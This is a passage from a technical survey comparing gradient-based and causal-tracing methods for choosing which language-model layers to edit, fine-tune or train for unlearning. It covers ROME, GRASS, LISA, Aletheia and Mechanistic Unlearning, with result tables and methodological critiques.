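1. Set aside about 10% of the questions as a proxy set (roughly 100 for ZSRE).
2. For each question, compute two gradients with respect to each layer's MLP weights: $g_\ell$ for the loss on the model's old answer and $g'_\ell$ for the loss on the new one.
3. Take the dot product of the two gradients in each layer and add up the results over the proxy questions:

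$$\phi_\ell = \sum_i g_{\ell,i}^\top\, g'_{\ell,i}.$$

4. Discard layers whose scores are outliers, and choose the highest-scoring layer that remains.
5. Make all the other edits in that layer.

Suppose one layer has gradients (3, 1) and (2, 1) for a question, and another has (4, 0) and (0, 4). The first layer scores 7 and the second scores 0, although the second has larger gradients.

Datta and colleagues justify the score by showing that a high value guarantees that a small weight change is enough to lower the new answer's loss. To first order, the shortest change that lowers this loss by $\delta$ has length $\delta/\|g'_\ell\|$, and the dot product gives an upper limit on this length. But the length depends only on the new answer's gradient, so the argument supports ranking layers by $\|g'_\ell\|$ at least as strongly as ranking them by the dot product. A positive dot product also means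 that a small gradient step towards the new answer makes the old answer more likely too. The score may therefore favor layers that influence many possible answers to the question, rather than layers that are good at replacing one answer with another.

When Datta and colleagues ranked layers by $\|g'_\ell\|$ alone on WikiBio, they got the same results as with the full method for LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. The dot product helped only in GPT-2 XL, where it raised the overall score from 0.49 to 0.73.

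### Gains over other ways of choosing

The usual way to choose an editing layer is causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The table compares it with Layer Gradient Analysis and with the average of three random layers, using R-ROME on ZSRE. The last column gives the share of tokens in unrelated answers that stayed the same.

| Model | Choice of layer | New answer | Reworded question | Unrelated answers |
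|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 85.4% | 59.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Causal tracing | 96.7% | 74.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Layer gradients | 98.5% | 81.5% | 95.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Random | 95.8% | 81.2% | 98.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Causal tracing | 95.9% | 88.6% | 99.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Layer gradients | 96.3% | 89.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | Random | 82.0% | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | Causal tracing | 85.8% | 70.4% | 94.2% |
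| Gemma3-12B | Layer gradients | 95.4% | 88.0% | 77.4% |

The gradient method produced the new answer most reliably in all three models, but in Gemma3-12B it also disturbed unrelated answers much more than causal tracing did. On ZSRE, the only dataset with a random comparison, even randomly chosen layers produced the new answer 95.8% of the time in LLaMA2-7B, which left little room for improvement.

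On the other datasets the advantage was less consistent. For GPT-2 XL on WikiBio, the layer chosen by the gradient method gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for causal tracing and 82.6% for the best fixed layer. On WikiRecent, SaLEM, an older gradient method, did slightly better in the same model. When Datta and colleagues made ten ZSRE edits in a row, the gradient method did better than causal tracing in GPT-2 XL (83% against 51%) but worse in Gemma3-12B (49% against 65%). It was also 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, which is its clearest practical advantage.

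The best layer to edit also depends on the goal. For Gemma3-12B on ZSRE, layer 18 was best for producing the new answer, layer 40 for producing it when the question was reworded, layer 11 for preserving unrelated answers, and layer 22 for answering questions whose answers follow from the edited fact. If the best layer to edit showed where the model stores its facts, the same layer should be best on all four tests.

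### Edits that override a fact from elsewhere

Three years earlier, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, directly tested whether edits work best in the layers where causal tracing locates a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. Causal tracing adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually stops the model from giving the correct answer. It then restores saved activations from the normal run, here in five adjacent MLPs at one token, and measures how much of the correct answer's lost probability returns.

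For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some activations raised the probability to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and tried to predict how well each edit would work. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the success of ROME edits, and adding the tracing effect for that fact at that layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and success was slightly negative (−0.13).

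One reason for this result is that ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little left for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

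An edit can work at a layer that didn't supply the original answer, because it can override what other layers contribute. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when a score is positive and "Rome" when it is negative. For France, layer 5 adds 3 to the score and layer 8 adds nothing. Tracing correctly identifies layer 5 as the source of the answer. But an editor can make layer 8 add −5 whenever the subject is France, which brings the score to −2 and changes the answer to "Rome". The gradient of the score with respect to either layer's output is 1, which shows that a change in either layer would affect the answer but not which layer supplied "Paris".

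Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing is used to find which activations carry the fact as the model runs, while editing requires finding where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. Layer Gradient Analysis addresses the second question, so its successes don't contradict their result.

The two studies also suggest that a layer's suitability for editing is mostly a property of the model, much like the shape of its gradient profile. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer mattered far more to an edit's success than how strongly tracing linked the fact to that layer. Datta and colleagues found that one layer suited most facts. The best layer on one dataset's proxy questions also worked well on other datasets, where accuracy on the new answers was only 1.8 percentage points lower on average.

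### Sampling layers during fine-tuning

A gradient is better suited to predicting the effects of fine-tuning than those of a single large edit, because fine-tuning takes many small steps. If plain gradient descent changes only layer $\ell$, with step size $\eta$, the first step lowers the loss by about $\eta\|g_\ell\|^2$. Updating a layer with twice the gradient norm therefore lowers the loss about four times as much. The prediction gets worse as the weights move and the gradients change.

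*GRASS* deals with this by measuring the gradients repeatedly. The score for layer $\ell$ over $T$ training steps is

$$m_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{\|g_{\ell,t}\|^2}{n_\ell}},$$

where $n_\ell$ is the layer's number of weights, as in the correction for parameter count described earlier. The method works as follows:

1. It processes 150 batches of training data without changing the weights, to get a first score for every layer.
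2. It converts the scores into probabilities, $p_\ell = e^{m_\ell/\tau}/\sum_j e^{m_j/\tau}$. With $\tau = 1$, layers scoring 2 and 1 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. A smaller $\tau$ favors the higher score more strongly.
3. It draws a few layers (two in the main experiments), trains only those for 25 steps, updates their scores and draws again. The frozen layers keep their old scores.

The main comparison is with LISA, which gives every layer the same chance of being chosen. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems. The middle column shows results for a version that calculates the probabilities only once, before training.

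| Model | Equal chances (LISA) | Fixed gradient probabilities | Updated gradient probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 33.6% | 30.7% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 56.5% | 59.0% | 60.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 56.6% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

Updating the probabilities beat equal probabilities in all three models, and also on eight commonsense tests, by 0.7 to 1.3 points. The fixed version was worse than equal probabilities in one model, no different in another and better in the third. A gradient profile of the pretrained model therefore did not reliably show which layers to train, even for the next stage of training on the same data.

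Some of GRASS's remaining advantage over LISA comes from other settings. LISA switched layers every 10 steps and used a higher learning rate on arithmetic. When GRASS also switched every 10 steps, LLaMA2-7B scored 57.1%, only half a point above its score with LISA.

The researchers also compared the gradient profiles for commonsense and arithmetic tasks. In TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, layer 20 had consistently high scores on commonsense data but was less prominent on arithmetic. The ranking of layers also differed between tasks in the two larger models. These differences don't clearly show that recall and reasoning use different layers, because the commonsense data mixes the two, with school science questions alongside questions about everyday situations. The plots for TinyLlama show normalized scores, which can make small differences look large.

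### Training half the layers

Saket (2026), in *Aletheia*, used a simpler method that chooses layers once. It adds up each layer's gradient norm over five batches,

$$s_\ell = \sum_{b=1}^{5}\|\nabla_{\theta_\ell} L(x_b)\|,$$

and applies LoRA fine-tuning only to the half of the layers with the highest totals. Unlike *GRASS*, it doesn't correct for parameter count.

In ten models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, choosing layers by their gradients made training 23% faster on average than applying LoRA to every layer. But the speed comes from training fewer layers, and choosing half of them at random would probably save about as much time. Saket didn't test random selection, so the experiments can't show whether choosing by gradient is any better.

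Training only the selected layers gave scores on general benchmarks close to those of full LoRA. In the four main models of the second set of experiments, the differences on GSM8K ranged from 0 to −1.7 points, on a sample of 200 questions. These benchmarks mostly test for side effects, because the training data consisted of general instructions. On held-out examples similar to the training data, training only the selected layers gave a higher loss than full LoRA, even with 25% more training steps. The loss was 0.354 versus 0.309 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.716 versus 0.648 for Llama-3.1-8B.

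Saket reports that in most models the top half of the layers had more than 80% of the total gradient, and suggests that the other layers mostly pass information through. A small gradient doesn't show this, because the gradient doesn't measure how much a layer adds to the residual stream. Saket also doesn't list the chosen layers or compare reasoning data with factual data.

*Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* reports better results with its method than with training four random layers. However, its method lets the number of trained layers vary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing layers by gradient. Abbes and colleagues fixed the number at six and found no reliable advantage for high-gradient layers.

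### Forgetting without losing other knowledge

Removing knowledge involves two aims, since the model should forget some facts and keep the rest. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, score each layer by the ratio

$$\frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_\ell} L_{\text{forget}}\|}{\|\nabla_{\theta_\ell} L_{\text{retain}}\| + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A layer with norms of 6 on both sets scores 1, while a layer with norms of 3 and 1 scores 3, so the method prefers the second despite its smaller gradients. The ratio also cancels the scale of the weights, as in the earlier comparison of two datasets. The method starts with a few high-scoring layers and adds the next one whenever the model still remembers too much.

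On invented facts in Llama-3.2-1B, this lowered a memorization score from 58 to 30 out of 100, compared with 42 for similar training without layer selection. The score for retained knowledge fell from 29 to 24, compared with 21 without layer selection. SURE, an older method, lowered the memorization score further, to 21, but also lowered the retained knowledge score further, to 20.

Ranjan and colleagues also report that the forgetting survives quantization, which rounds weights to save memory. With a rounding step of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.31 to 0.33 still rounds to 0.3, so the change is lost, while a move to 0.37 survives because it rounds to 0.4. Concentrating training in any few layers could produce larger changes per weight, so surviving quantization doesn't show that the method found where the facts were.

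### Layers that look up a fact and layers that output it

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) compared two ways of choosing which components to train in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The first scored components by their effect on the answer, using causal tracing or attribution patching. The second selected the MLPs that add a fact to the model's representation of the subject. To find these MLPs, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so the researchers trained the MLPs in those layers.

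Attribution patching gave its highest MLP scores to later layers, which the researchers believe extract the fact and turn it into an answer.

The researchers then trained the models to forget the sport of every basketball player in the dataset. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport, first when given the prompt used in training and then when given a multiple-choice question.

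| Components trained | Training prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Training the components chosen by attribution patching removed the answer completely in one format but left most of it available in another. Training the lookup MLPs worked much better, but their 11% accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports, so the models may partly have learned to avoid answering "basketball". Training random components caused almost no forgetting, even on the training prompt. That training used a learning rate tuned for causal tracing, so a different setting might have made it a stronger baseline.

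Guo and colleagues also tested whether the original knowledge would come back. After editing the models to change the sports of 16 or 64 individual athletes, they retrained them on the true sports of half the athletes and tested the other half. Up to 63% of the original accuracy returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. But training the whole model, all the MLPs or random components was competitive with training the lookup MLPs, so the result is better evidence against the layers chosen by causal tracing than for the lookup layers in particular. The same test on more varied facts couldn't distinguish the methods, since no more than 7% came back after any of them.

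The classifiers could also still detect the original sport in early layers after the edits guided by output. This was partly inevitable because changing a late layer can't alter what earlier layers compute. The result still helps explain how the multiple-choice questions could recover the answer, if the fact was still there and the edits had changed only one route from it to the output.

Later work also suggests that the choice of layer matters for forgetting. *KUDA* (2026) finds that targeting layers with a large causal effect through their MLPs balances forgetting and general performance better than targeting layers with a large effect through attention. Boglioni and colleagues planted personal data in known weights and found that training those weights made the data harder to recover. Location may therefore matter more for lasting removal than for changing an answer. Boglioni and colleagues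 warn, though, that checking one attribution method against another shows only whether the two agree.

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, attribution patching found components where training could remove the answer to the scored prompt. Because it measured only that prompt, it couldn't show whether the fact would survive in other formats. The evidence from editing and fine-tuning supports a similarly narrow use of weight gradients, which is to predict how a particular loss will respond to small changes in a layer's weights. The gradients need recalculating as those weights change.
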